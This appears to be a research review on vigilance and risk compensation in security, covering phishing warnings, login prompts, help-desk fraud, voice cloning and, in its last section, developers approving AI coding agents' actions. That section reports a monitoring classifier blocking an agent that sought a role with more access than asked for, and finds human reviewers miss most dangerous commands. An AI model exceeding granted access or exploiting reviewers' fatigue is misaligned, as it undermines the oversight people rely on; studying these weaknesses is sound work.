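| After the click on a link | Phishing links visited | Genuine links visited |
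|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.5% | 90.6% |
| A page displayed the address and asked for confirmation | 57.2% | 87.9% |
| The person dragged pieces of the address into place | 61.0% | 89.4% |
| The person had to identify the site's domain | 35.0% | 82.1% |

A domain is the part of a web address that determines whose site it is, such as "com-login.com" in "paypal.com-login.com". People in the last group had to pick the domain from a list, highlight it or type it. If their answer didn't match the real address, they saw an error message but could still go ahead.

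Dragging the pieces into place worked no better than the simple confirmation page. It kept people busy but could not reveal a mistake, a problem similar to the one Bainbridge's plant operators had with their written logs. Dragging took about as long as highlighting the domain, which was considerably more effective against most kinds of deceptive address, so the delay alone does not explain the benefit of highlighting.

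The typing task worked especially well against addresses with a small misspelling, such as "paypai" for "paypal". People visited 79% of these addresses without help and 17% with the typing task. Many typed the name they expected, and the software then showed them the difference.

People who had to identify the domain also avoided more genuine links, so some of the gain could have come from greater suspicion. A rough calculation from the table, using signal detection theory, gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.7 with no help, 1.0 with the confirmation page and 1.3 with the tasks. These figures pool the answers of many people, but they suggest that the tasks made people better at telling phishing links from genuine ones, as well as more cautious. The confirmation page also helped somewhat, at least the first few times.

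A single role-play session cannot show what would happen after months of use. There is reason to expect some decline, because even on genuine links people got 19% of the typing tasks and 30% of the highlighting tasks wrong. They went ahead anyway about nine times in ten, and were usually right to. People would soon get used to clicking through an error message that is so often a false alarm.

The tasks also slowed people by seven to ten seconds on average. At eight seconds each, 40 links a day would take more than five minutes out of a limited compliance budget. Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues recommend using such tasks only sporadically.

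### Repeated login prompts

Login approval shows how much the form of a prompt can matter. Many organisations protect accounts with a password and a second step on the owner's phone. In the older design, the owner enters the password on a computer, gets a notification on the phone, and completes the login with one tap on "Approve". Almost every notification follows the owner's own login attempt, so approving soon becomes routine.

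An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger the same notification. If the owner ignores it, the attacker tries again, perhaps dozens of times in the middle of the night, until the owner taps "Approve" by mistake or to stop the notifications. If an owner has a 1% chance of approving any single unexpected prompt, the chance of approving at least one of 50 is about 40%. The real chance could be lower, because so many prompts look suspicious, or higher, because a tired person gives in.

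With number matching, the login screen displays a number, usually two digits, which the owner must type into the phone instead of tapping to approve. If an attacker starts the login, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so the owner doesn't know what to type. It would be much weaker to show the number on both screens and ask whether they match, because the owner could tap "Yes" without looking.

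In October 2022, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommended number matching for organisations that could not yet adopt phishing-resistant login methods. Microsoft made it compulsory for push notifications in its Authenticator app in May 2023. These dates show how quickly the practice spread, but not how many fraudulent logins it prevented. Even a large fall in successful attacks would be hard to attribute to number matching alone, because organisations strengthened other defences and attackers changed their methods in the same years.

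The main argument for number matching is that a careless tap no longer lets anyone in, so account owners do not have to be more suspicious than before. This makes it more dependable than a warning, whose effect can fade with repetition.

An attacker can still get around number matching by tricking the account owner into cooperating. A fake login page can pass the owner's password to the real site and display the number the site returns. The attacker can also phone the owner, claim to be from IT support and read the number out. The owner can then type it in, and the account is safe only if the owner finds the call suspicious.

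## What contact centre incidents and tests show

Attackers also phone the staff who can reset a login or move a customer's money. The most direct test of whether silent verification makes those staff easier to fool would be to count the impostors that the same agents stop before and after their bank introduces the software. The evidence here comes from test calls, a lawsuit and experiments with voices and phone calls, and none of it includes that comparison.

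### Questioning callers by hand

Manual checks were weak before any software replaced them. Intervoice, a US company that sold voice automation, commissioned test calls to 20 UK financial institutions. The callers said they had forgotten their security password and asked to make a transaction anyway. At nine of the 20, according to Finextra, agents accepted an easier check based on details such as a landline number, a recent direct debit or the mother's maiden name, which a thief could find in a stolen bag or online. Three credit card providers required no password for a £500 balance transfer.

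Intervoice stood to gain from a bad result, and its director used the result to recommend voice authentication. The count of nine is probably accurate, but it only weakly supports the recommendation, because banks with voice checks often fall back on the same questions when a match fails. The callers were also the real account holders, so the test shows how readily agents move to an easier question but doesn't measure how many impostors could answer it.

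The fewer frauds agents catch to begin with, the less protection a bank can lose when their vigilance drops. If software stops 80 of every 100 frauds and agents check the other 20, a fall in the agents' catch rate from 60% to 10% lets ten more through, while a fall from 20% to 10% lets through only two more.

### The Clorox help desk

A much more expensive failure occurred at the help desk of Clorox, the US maker of bleach and other household products. Cognizant, an IT services company, had run the desk for more than a decade. Clorox employees called it when they lost a password or needed to reset a login device. Clorox is suing Cognizant over a cyberattack in August 2023, and The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes the complaint.

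Clorox says the required procedure was clear. From January 2023, agents had to use MyID, a tool that verified employees and let them reset their own passwords. If MyID was unavailable, agents had to ask for the caller's username and manager's name. After a reset, they had to email the employee and the manager.

According to the complaint, someone called on August 11, 2023, and asked for a new password to an employee's account with Okta, a login service. The agent asked the caller to connect to Clorox's private network first. The caller had no password for that either, and the agent reset both without checking who was calling. The caller then said the second login step wasn't working, and the agent reset that too. Later that day the caller got the second step and the Okta password reset again, and had the phone number for text-message codes changed. The attacker used this access to identify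 an employee in IT security, and got that person's account reset in two more calls.

The complaint includes partial transcripts. In one, quoted in a Reuters report published by Carrier Management, the caller says they can't connect without a password, and the agent answers, "So let me provide the password to you OK?"

Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours. To contain it, the company took its systems offline, paused manufacturing and processed orders by hand. It puts its losses at $380 million, including about $49 million for repairing the damage, with most of the rest from lost business.

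Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow help-desk service, which it performed reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It also called Clorox's security system "inept". On March 25, 2026, Atkins (2026), in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*, reported that a California judge had dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit proceed. The ruling does not establish that the allegations are true. Maxie Reynolds, a social engineering expert who is not involved in the case, told Reuters that a fair assessment would require the full transcripts.

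If the complaint is accurate, the help desk skipped a manual step. No invisible check had assured the agents that the caller was genuine, so the case is poor evidence that such checks make staff complacent. Clorox alleges that the agents did not follow the procedure from before 2023 either, and the published accounts don't show how they treated callers before MyID arrived. It is therefore unclear whether agents had got out of the habit of asking questions because MyID normally did the verifying.

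The case is better evidence against relying on visible friction. The desk allegedly granted one request after another without a check, which looks more like normal practice than a single lapse. Nearly everyone who calls a company help desk is an employee with a real problem, so an agent who skips the questions will rarely help an impostor. The questions also worked only if the agent was willing to ask them.

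The emails to the employee and the manager also depended on the agent. If the reset software had sent them automatically, they might have alerted the real employee to the attack within minutes, however trusting the agent was.

A lawsuit also cannot show how often agents stop attackers, because companies sue over the calls that went wrong and there is little public record of the calls in which agents turned attackers away.

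### How well people recognise a synthetic voice

The attacker at Clorox apparently didn't need to imitate a particular person's voice. An impostor trying to pass a bank's voice check has to sound like the customer, which is now possible with cloning software. If the check accepts the clone, one of the few defences left is the agent hearing that something is wrong.

*ASVspoof 2019* (2019) describes a large early test of that defence. The researchers asked 1,145 people to imagine working in a bank's call centre and to judge recordings by sound alone. In one task they decided whether a voice was human or artificial, and in the other they compared it with an earlier recording of the customer. The researchers warned them that rejecting too many callers would lead real customers to complain.

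Listeners judged that the best of the 13 synthetic voices matched the customer as well as the customer's own recordings did. That voice also defeated the voice-matching software. The software's equal error rate is its error rate at the threshold where it wrongly accepts impostors as often as it wrongly rejects customers. This rate was 2.5% against ordinary human impostors and 58% against the best synthetic voice. The second figure is worse than guessing because the fakes tended to match the voiceprint better than the customers' own speech did.

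However, listeners easily recognised two other voices as fake, even though a separate program for detecting artificial speech had error rates of 26% and 20% on them. In 2019, an attentive agent could therefore have caught some impostors whom the software missed, and complacency would make those catches less likely.

Later listening tests suggest that people detect fake speech too poorly for much to be lost if agents become less vigilant. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) played single clips in English or Mandarin to people who knew that some were fake. Listeners correctly identified 73% of the fakes and 68% of the real clips. Hearing five examples of fake speech beforehand helped only slightly. Accuracy was higher, at 86%, when people heard a real and a fake version of the same sentence and had to pick the fake, but an agent never has both versions to compare.

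These rates would be of little use at the invented bank, where two of the 942 calls that the software passes come from impostors. If both impostors used synthetic voices, agents who performed like these listeners would suspect one or both of them, along with about 300 genuine customers. No bank would tolerate that many false alarms, so agents would soon require much stronger evidence before suspecting a caller. The listeners' sensitivity (d′) works out at about 1.1. At that level, signal detection theory predicts that agents who treat a miss as 22 times as bad as a false alarm, as assumed earlier, would catch about 1% of synthetic voices by sound alone.

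Two studies from 2026 tested synthetic voices in scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people judged whether the voices in 16 call openings of 10 to 15 seconds were human or synthetic. Two men and two commercial synthetic voices had read the same four scripts, calmly and urgently. Participants identified the voice correctly 37.5% of the time, and their sensitivity, a measure of how well they could tell the two kinds of voice apart, was close to zero.

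Bhatti and colleagues describe this as worse than chance, but the score is low partly because they counted "unsure" answers as wrong. The test used only four voices, so the result may also reflect those voices as much as synthetic speech in general. The participants' reasons are more informative. Many took an "um" or a pause as a sign of a human speaker, although the researchers had scripted the same hesitations for both human and synthetic voices. The 41% who had done a cybersecurity awareness programme got 9.6 of the 16 clips wrong on average, hardly better than the overall average of ten.

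In the other, far larger study, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 US adults a recording or transcript of a call and asked what they would do. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% said they would or might comply, rising to 36% for a caller posing as a relative in distress. Because the calls were hypothetical and the figures include people who were unsure, they don't show how many people would have handed over money.

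The team's own summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, reports that participants correctly identified AI voices 70% of the time but human voices only 24% to 46% of the time. They seem to have suspected most voices of being AI. The 70% figure is uncertain, because the summary also gives rates of only 51% to 54% for frequent AI users and people who never use AI, without explaining the discrepancy.

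Publicity about voice cloning may therefore have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling fakes from real voices.

Heiding and colleagues found that a caller's persuasiveness predicted compliance better than anything else they measured, whether or not people thought the voice was human. This suggests that training agents to listen for robotic speech is mostly a waste of time. Agents are probably better off focusing on what the caller asks for, such as a second password reset in one day or a new phone number for login codes.

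### A machine's verdict on a voice

Friction can also give the agent better evidence. *PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024) tested a method in which agents ask a caller they suspect to do something that live voice-cloning software handles badly, such as whispering or talking with a hand cupped over the mouth. One such task takes about six seconds.

The researchers then tested whether people could recognise the fakes, and whether a machine's verdict helped. They recruited people online to judge recordings, half of which were fake, and chose fakes that closely matched the copied voices. Each participant answered, saw the verdict and could then change their answer. The participants knew the verdicts were right 87.7% of the time.

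| What the caller did | Correct without the verdict | Correct after seeing the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Spoke normally | 52.2% | 66.7% |
| Whispered | 69.6% | 78.1% |
| Spoke in a high voice | 84.5% | 90.5% |
| Cupped a hand over the mouth | 84.9% | 91.2% |
| Played instrumental music while speaking | 89.2% | 94.6% |
| Average of all 11 conditions | 72.6% | 79.4% |

With normal speech, people were practically guessing. Their accuracy rose by 33 percentage points when the speaker cupped a hand, and by about 15 points when they heard normal speech but were given the machine's verdict. Like typing a website's domain, the cupped hand makes a fake easier to detect without requiring the person to be more alert. The advantage may shrink as cloning software improves. Six of the nine tasks from an earlier study no longer worked well against the newer software that Mittal and colleagues used.

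The machine's wrong verdicts also led participants to switch from a right answer to a wrong one 30% of the time, while its right verdicts led them to correct a wrong answer 45% of the time. Adding a short explanation of the verdict did not significantly change how often they accepted a correction.

When Mittal and colleagues let the machine overrule people whenever it was more confident, accuracy rose to 84.5%, far better than people alone but still below the 87.7% that the machine achieved by itself. These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that people and machines complement each other. In the face-matching experiments, people using an aid also did better than people alone but worse than the aid by itself.

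This experiment comes closest to an agent with a voice check, but its participants had committed to an answer before they saw the machine's verdict. An agent may see "Authenticated" before forming any opinion of the caller, and would then have no earlier judgement to defend. The 30% figure could therefore be too low for a call centre. It also combines fakes that the machine accepted with real voices that it rejected, and only the accepted fakes correspond to an impostor who gets past a bank's software.

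### Caller ID and the person who answers

Caller ID has given customers an identity cue for decades. It displays a number, and sometimes a name, without any effort from the person who answers, but attackers can falsify it. If people rely on it too much, a false name should make a scam more likely to succeed.

Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019), in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, tested this on the work numbers of 3,000 university staff who did not know about the study. An automatic dialler called the numbers in ten groups of 300, playing each group a different recorded message. Anyone who pressed 1 to continue was asked for the last four digits of their Social Security number. The system recorded only that they had pressed a key, then told them about the study. The researchers counted people who entered digits as possibly tricked unless they later said the call had not convinced them.

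Two groups heard the same message about withheld pay. For one group, the phone also displayed the name "W-2 Administration" (the W-2 is the American tax form for wages). The researchers had the university add this name to its internal directory; they did not falsify a real department's number.

The call possibly tricked 10.3% of the group that saw the name and 7.0% of the group that did not. This difference was not significant (adjusted p = 0.588), although Tu and colleagues call false caller ID "incredibly effective". A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of displaying the name runs from one percentage point fewer victims to eight points more. In the group that saw the name, 35 people entered digits, compared with 30 in the other group, which accounts for half of the gap. The other half arose because fewer of the 35 than of the 30 said in the survey afterwards that they had been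 unconvinced.

The area code had a clearer effect. A message about a tax lawsuit possibly tricked 4.0% of recipients when it came from a toll-free number and 0.7% when it came from a Washington, DC, number. The difference was significant, but it rests on 12 people in the first group and two in the second. The content of the call seems to have mattered more than either cue. Messages about pay or a bonus from the university possibly tricked 6.5% of recipients, compared with 0.5% for messages about taxes from a Washington number. These calls also differed in area code, so content may not explain the whole gap.

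All these rates understate the danger to someone who picks up the phone, because most of the calls went to voicemail.

One department, the journalism school, identified the calls as a scam within three hours and later warned all its staff by email. As with the reported phishing emails, a few alert people could protect many others, but the school had less than 2% of the phone numbers in the study.

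A cloned voice can make a faked phone number more convincing. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes calls in the cloned voice of a relative or friend that appeared to come from that person's own number. Participants found the combination highly persuasive, and the only immediate defence they could think of was a codeword agreed in advance. The study had only 14 participants, half of whom lent their voices, and it can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the number.

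None of this evidence shows that caller ID has made people less careful in general. To test that, researchers would have to compare people who are used to caller ID with similar people who are not, and give both the same scam call without a name on the screen. The university experiment tested only whether a false cue misleads people once it appears.

### What a convincing trial would measure

A bank could test its agents properly by randomly assigning them to different versions of the job. Four groups would be enough to separate the effects of the changes that happen together when a check becomes invisible.

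| Group | What the software does | What the agent does | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Questions every caller | Nothing |
| 2 | Turns away flagged callers | Questions everyone else | Nothing |
| 3 | Turns away flagged callers | Questions everyone else | "Authenticated" |
| 4 | Turns away flagged callers | Questions callers only if suspicious | "Authenticated" |

Agents in group 2 would not know about the software, so any difference from group 1 would come from the rarity of impostors. Group 3 would add the effect of the verdict, and group 4 would add the effect of handing over the check.

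The bank could then have testers call in the name of customers who had agreed to take part, and set the software to pass them so that every group faced the same calls. The testers should use the same mix of scripts and voices in each group and each month. Some calls should contain signs that an agent can notice without asking questions, such as a second person whispering answers. Otherwise group 4 would do worse simply because its agents ask fewer questions, even if they listened just as carefully.

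The main result would be the share of test impostors that agents stop. The bank should also count the genuine customers that agents wrongly turn away. It should start measuring before the software is introduced and continue for at least a year, with separate results for new staff who have never routinely questioned callers. Briefly returning group 4 to manual questioning at the end would test whether its agents had lost skill.

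Such a trial would be large but feasible. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50%, the bank would need nearly 400 test calls per group. Detecting a fall from 60% to 30% would take only about 40. The bank can't use fewer agents and test each one often, because frequent tests would make impostors less rare. An agent at the invented bank meets about two impostors a month among passed calls, so one test call a month would raise that number by half. One test every six months would raise it much less, but each group would then need about 400 agents to detect the smaller fall within half a year.

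Testing customers would require a different trial. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) offers a partial model. It simulated a phone scam in which the caller claimed to work for a public prosecutor. One group received no alerts, while two others received different alerts from an AI system. At each stage of the call, participants said whether they thought it was a scam. They knew from the start that it might be, which probably made them more suspicious than a surprise call would have.

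To test for complacency, researchers would have to let one group use a reliable alert on their own phones for several weeks, then send them a scam call that the alert misses. A second group would get the same call without ever having had the alert. If the alert makes people complacent, more of the first group should fall for the scam.

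## What staff and customers believe about their protection

Risk compensation depends on how protected people feel. Click records and test calls don't reveal this, so researchers have to ask.

### Feeling safe at the bank

Conway, Taib and colleagues (2017), in *A Qualitative Investigation of Bank Employee Experiences of Information Security and Phishing*, interviewed 18 employees of a large financial institution, 14 in New Zealand and four in Australia. Eight had technical or operational jobs, and only four worked in customer service, support or sales. The interviewers spoke to each employee by phone for 30 minutes without knowing their name. The interviewers had 38 questions, on subjects such as how people handled suspicious emails and whose job it was to prevent attacks, but most employees had time to answer only some of them.

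When asked whether they felt vulnerable to security threats, most of those who answered said they did not. One said "Not in the slightest", and another mentioned the bank's "good processes". The few who felt at all vulnerable knew a lot about security.

Conway and colleagues link this confidence to how visible security was at the bank, which ran phishing drills, training and awareness events. They suggest that visible security makes people feel safe, which leads to poor practice. Their best example came from one of the bank's security staff. An employee who received a suspicious email at home forwarded it to a work address and opened it there, thinking this was the safest thing to do.

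This complicates the case against invisible checks, because here visible protection seemed to lower people's guard. But the employee was presumably counting on filters and antivirus software, which work silently, so knowing about them was enough. A bank that advertises a silent voice check could therefore end up with agents who no longer practise questioning callers and also feel well protected.

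The evidence that confidence led to poor practice is thin. The forwarded email is a single second-hand story, and nobody measured whether the confident employees handled email worse than the others. Employees felt more vulnerable at home, so risk compensation should have made them more careful there, yet they often described being laxer. They said less was at stake at home, since a mistake at work could also damage the bank.

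Refunds also made losses seem smaller. The employees were customers of the bank they worked for, which had refunded everyone who reported fraudulent transactions, though in one case only partly. One victim was so pleased with the quick refund that "whatever happens after that, doesn't really matter".

Two less prominent findings may matter more for catching fraud. Many employees weren't sure where to take a question about security. And those who had fallen for a scam told their colleagues only if they considered themselves good with computers. The others kept quiet out of embarrassment. If people hide their mistakes, their colleagues hear about fewer successful attacks, and hearing about them is one of the few things that seems to restore attention.

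*Risk homeostasis and security fatigue* (2023) reports interviews with 12 data specialists at another large financial company, who said they adjusted their behaviour to risk and grew tired of security demands. The paper concludes that this confirms the relevance of risk homeostasis, the theory that people keep their risk constant. Self-reports from 12 people can illustrate the theory, but they can't show that anyone's total risk stayed the same.

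### Do careless people buy more protection?

*The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software* (Jardine, 2020) tested a revised version of risk homeostasis with a survey of 1,072 people. Users of commercial antivirus software were significantly more likely than nonusers to report a security incident in the past year.

One explanation is that the software made them careless. Another is that people who already took more risks were more likely to install protection (reverse causation). A made-up example shows how misleading reverse causation can be. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people visit risky websites and that most of them install antivirus software, while most careful people don't. The software halves the chance of infection, from 40% to 20% for risk-takers and from 4% to 2% for careful people, and nobody changes their behaviour.

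| | With antivirus | Without antivirus |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-takers infected | 48 of 240 | 24 of 60 |
| Careful people infected | 4 of 200 | 20 of 500 |
| All people infected | 52 of 440 (12%) | 44 of 560 (8%) |

The protected group has more infections, although the software helped everyone who used it. Antivirus software also alerts its users to infections that other people never notice, so its users report more infections.

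Jardine corrected for reverse causation and differences in information, and the gap remained. This makes the result more credible than a simple comparison, but these corrections depend on assumptions that researchers can't fully check with a survey.

Other estimates in the study fit compensation somewhat better. Among people who did not use commercial antivirus software, those who saw certain email habits as riskier reported somewhat fewer incidents. Users of the software did not show this pattern, as if knowing about a danger no longer led them to avoid it. The software's apparent harm faded by about seven percentage points per year of use, and after five years Jardine could no longer detect a difference between users and nonusers in how their view of email risks related to their incidents.

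If years of trouble-free use made people complacent, the harm should grow instead. People may expect too much of new software and then learn its limits, or those who keep having trouble may give it up. The loss of skill that Bainbridge feared would instead appear only as experienced staff left. A bank that watched its agents only in the first year, or only in the fifth, could miss one of these effects.

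People can also be wrong about what protects them. Virus Bulletin's *US users overestimating PC security* (2007) describes a study that compared the security software American users thought they had with what was on their computers. 73% thought they had anti-spyware software, but only 55% did. Antivirus software was present on 94% of the machines, but only just over half had updated it in the past month. These figures are old, but they show how a survey can count people as protected when their software does little.

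Pearman, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Compensation in Home-User Computer Security Behavior*, avoided part of this problem by observing more than 200 Windows users' computers for over a year. They also surveyed 114 of those users and 135 online workers. People with antivirus software were more likely to have turned off system updates and to say that they delayed or declined updates, but neither difference was significant. The only significant difference was that they were more likely to have had a virus in the past, and having had a virus is a good reason to install antivirus software.

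Pearman and colleagues saw signs of risk compensation in some written answers. One person liked "to poke around on the Internet" and needed something to clean up afterwards. Another had to visit untrustworthy websites for work and so felt antivirus software was necessary. Read literally, both answers describe the reverse of risk compensation, with risky browsing as the reason for getting the software.

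### Trust in the employer and a phishing test

Kearney and Kruger, in *Considering the influence of human trust in practical social engineering exercises*, combined a survey with a test of behaviour at a large utility company. All 40 employees surveyed thought the company protected email adequately and felt confident enough to do their online banking at work.

Kearney and Kruger then sent all employees a fake email that asked them to confirm their passwords under the company's new password rules and offered a chance to win a prize. About 1,400 people were logged on during the 12-hour test. Of these, 490 responded, and 312 (22% of those logged on) entered their correct password. The researchers suggest that staff trusted the company's defences and so took more risks.

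However, the researchers did not link the survey answers to the test results, so nobody knows whether the people who trusted the company most were the ones who gave away their passwords. Nearly everyone surveyed expressed trust, so there were few distrustful people to compare them with. The email also appeared to come from the employer, so an employee could have obeyed it out of trust in the supposed sender, without thinking about spam filters.

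Kearney and Kruger also report that 92% of those who entered their passwords had completed security training, which was compulsory. Without the completion rate for all staff, this figure doesn't show whether the training helped.

### Why compensation is hard to confirm

Renaud and Warkentin (2017), in *Risk homeostasis in information security*, reviewed the evidence for the theory and found none of it compelling, in security or in road safety. To test it properly, researchers would have to let people take real risks with their own data, which an ethics board would be unlikely to allow. In a simulation nothing real is at stake, and players may just be trying to win. Researchers also can't observe a person's target level of risk, only their behaviour, which changes for many reasons.

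In a survey of 176 people by Zhang and colleagues, which Renaud and Warkentin discuss, respondents who thought their technical protection was strong had weaker intentions to follow security policies. Their sense of control over their own behaviour mediated this link, so it need not reflect a wish to keep risk constant. The survey also measured intentions rather than actions.

James Hedlund, who studied road-safety rules, proposed four conditions that make compensation more likely. People must notice the safety measure, it must affect them, they must have a reason to change their behaviour, and they must be free to do so. Renaud and Warkentin doubt that antivirus software meets the first condition, because it mostly works out of sight. But an agent who sees "Authenticated" and wants to finish calls quickly meets all four, unless the bank requires the agent to ask the questions anyway.

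Noticing a change in protection may affect people's behavior more than the protection itself. In a driving experiment by Streff and Geller, people who drove without a seat belt and then put one on drove faster with it. There was no difference in speed between separate groups of belted and unbelted drivers. If security checks work the same way, agents who remember working without the software would relax the most, because new staff would have nothing to compare it with.

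Renaud and Warkentin consider comparing two similar organisations, one of which uses Google's mail servers because they detect phishing better. Both would tell staff about their filter and count successful attacks. Renaud and Warkentin admit that such organisations would be hard to find. Even if the two matched perfectly, the better filter would also make phishing rarer, so a lower catch rate among its users could result from the low-prevalence effect rather than compensation.

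Taking more risk in response to better protection can also be useful. In interviews by Ruoti and colleagues that Renaud and Warkentin cite, people were more willing to use credit cards online because they knew banks would refund fraudulent charges. This is sensible if the refund is reliable.

### Encryption that people can see

Designers can influence what people believe by showing or hiding a security mechanism. Much of the research on this is about encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the intended recipient can read it.

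An early study compared a secure email system that encrypted messages automatically with one that had people encrypt them by hand. Some users of the automatic system sent messages unencrypted by mistake, and some were unsure whether to trust it. People who encrypted by hand understood secure email better and made fewer mistakes. Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015) point out in *Helping Johnny Understand and Avoid Mistakes* that the two systems were different products, so something other than the friction of manual encryption may have caused the improvement.

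In *Leading Johnny to Water*, Atwater, Bocovich and colleagues (2015) followed up the suggestion that people trust encryption more when they can see the scrambled text and take part in the process. They found that trust differed between tools, but users still overwhelmingly preferred encryption built into their email, and a visible mechanism can't protect people who avoid using it.

Visible security can make an app more pleasant to use. Distler, Zollinger and colleagues (2019), in *Security*, had 38 people use one of two versions of an online voting app, and those whose version displayed its security mechanisms had a better experience overall.

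A much larger experiment covered online banking as well as voting. In *Complex, but in a good way*, Distler, Gutfleisch and colleagues showed 2,180 non-experts descriptions of such services, using different texts and images to represent encryption. Text about encryption made the service seem more secure and improved people's understanding, and more complex text had a larger effect on both. Images had no significant effect.

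However, the participants were judging a description, and a fraudulent website can display the same reassuring text as a real bank. Encryption also doesn't show that the person at the other end is honest. In a doctoral thesis, Distler therefore proposes designing technology to encourage or discourage a feeling of security, depending on how secure it is. A bank could, for example, tell customers that its voice check covers calls they make to the bank but not calls they receive.

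### When friction counts as a success

In 2020, Distler and colleagues proposed a framework of security-enhancing friction, with two requirements for a good interruption. It must reduce a specific risky behaviour compared with a design without it, and people's experience must recover afterwards so that they don't abandon the service. Designers can adjust the number of steps, the speed, the colours or the amount of typing. They should then measure how people feel during the interruption, after the task and after longer use.

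Distler and colleagues give a hypothetical example of failure in which a newspaper's sign-up page responds to each weak password by moving the sign-up button and making it fainter, without explaining why. People get annoyed and subscribe to another paper.

The framework sensibly calls for evidence of behaviour as well as opinion, though its examples were untested proposals. One of them, retyping the address behind a suspicious link, has some support from the later experiment in which typing a site's domain reduced visits to phishing sites.

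But a design can meet both requirements without making anyone more vigilant. Understanding is not the framework's main goal, and one of its examples, Chrome's redesigned certificate warning, changed what people clicked without improving their comprehension. Distler and colleagues also suggest that a slower interaction can satisfy a person's need for security. If people relax when they feel secure, as Conway and colleagues suspect, they could lose some of that benefit when they next face a threat that triggers no interruption.

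### From what people say to what they catch

Asking people is the most direct way to learn whether they know that a check exists and where they would report a suspicion. What they say about their own habits can also be useful. Distler and colleagues cite research by Redmiles and others in which people's reports about software updates tracked their measured behaviour fairly consistently.

How safe people feel is an unreliable guide to whether they miss threats. A bank with good filters probably is a safer place to open email than a home computer, and an employee who says so may still spot every attack that gets through. Conversely, the students in Skitka's flight simulation underestimated their automated aid and still missed events that it didn't announce.

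An employer could use harmless test emails to find out whether knowing about a phishing filter makes staff less vigilant. It could tell a randomly chosen half of its staff, accurately, how much phishing the filter stops, and then send everyone the same test emails. Both halves would have the same filter and see equally few attacks, so the rarity of attacks could not explain a difference between them. If the informed half clicked on more of the test emails or reported fewer, knowing about the filter would have made them less vigilant.

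## Studies of people who approve the actions of AI agents

Software developers who work with AI agents make dozens of security decisions a day. Each time an agent proposes an action, work stops until the developer approves or refuses it. Almost every request is harmless, which makes this a natural setting for studying approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny when someone has to approve many mostly harmless actions.

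### What an agent asks permission for

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that read files, edit them and run commands on the developer's computer. The model proposes an action, a surrounding program carries it out, and the model receives the result and proposes the next action. A task can take hundreds of rounds. The surrounding program determines which actions run immediately and which the developer reviews first.

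*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared the default settings of six products and found that they differ in which actions need the user's approval. When using its built-in file tools, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked before changing a file in the project and before accessing anything outside it. Cursor asked about neither. Google's Gemini CLI asked about changes inside the project and refused access outside it. Shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, are harder to sort because one line can do almost anything. Most of the products compare each command with a list of patterns and ask the developer about some of the matches.

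The developer then sees the command but not its effect. "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation step, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code setup.py contains. Even an alert reviewer may have too little information to judge it, like a bank agent with no recording of the real customer.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that reviews each action in the developer's place and aims to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Other actions go ahead without a prompt. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the classifier blocked the agent's attempt to use a role with full control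 of the account.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. For most actions it is invisible verification, since the developer has no reason to notice the check unless it blocks something.

### One dangerous command

Before the change, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

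Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command the other missed, and the remaining figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

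The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so people and software tended to miss the same commands. The combined catch rate is a + (1 − a)h, where *a* is the classifier's catch rate (89%) and *h* is the testers' catch rate on the commands it allowed (5%). This gives 89.6%, so a person answering every prompt as well as the testers did would have added only about half a percentage point to the classifier's result.

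A complete loss of vigilance would remove at most that half point on these commands. The estimate rests on six catches, so the true figure could easily be twice as large. It is small mainly because the testers caught so little of what the classifier missed. Vigilance would be well worth protecting in developers who caught 60% of those misses, since they would add almost seven points.

Real developers may do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and so had less reason to be alarmed by a command that would wipe a database. But even at four times the testers' success rate, developers would catch only 54%, so the classifier's lead seems much more certain than its exact size.

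Catch rates also don't measure false alarms. A classifier that blocked every command would score 100%, and Anthropic's article doesn't include the number of harmless commands that the testers or the classifier blocked in the experiment. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block, so the classifier is evidently not stopping everything. That figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were mistakes.

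Anthropic had an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, and agents that run for longer without interruption are more useful to its customers. The company also built the classifier, so the "clearly dangerous" commands may resemble those it designed the classifier to stop. An outside group could test this fairly easily by choosing its own commands and also reporting false alarms.

The catch rate also fell during the session. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, and it matches the habituation found with browser warnings. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. If testers who clicked quickly also got through more prompts, they made up more of the late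 group, and some of the drop comes from that difference rather than from fatigue.

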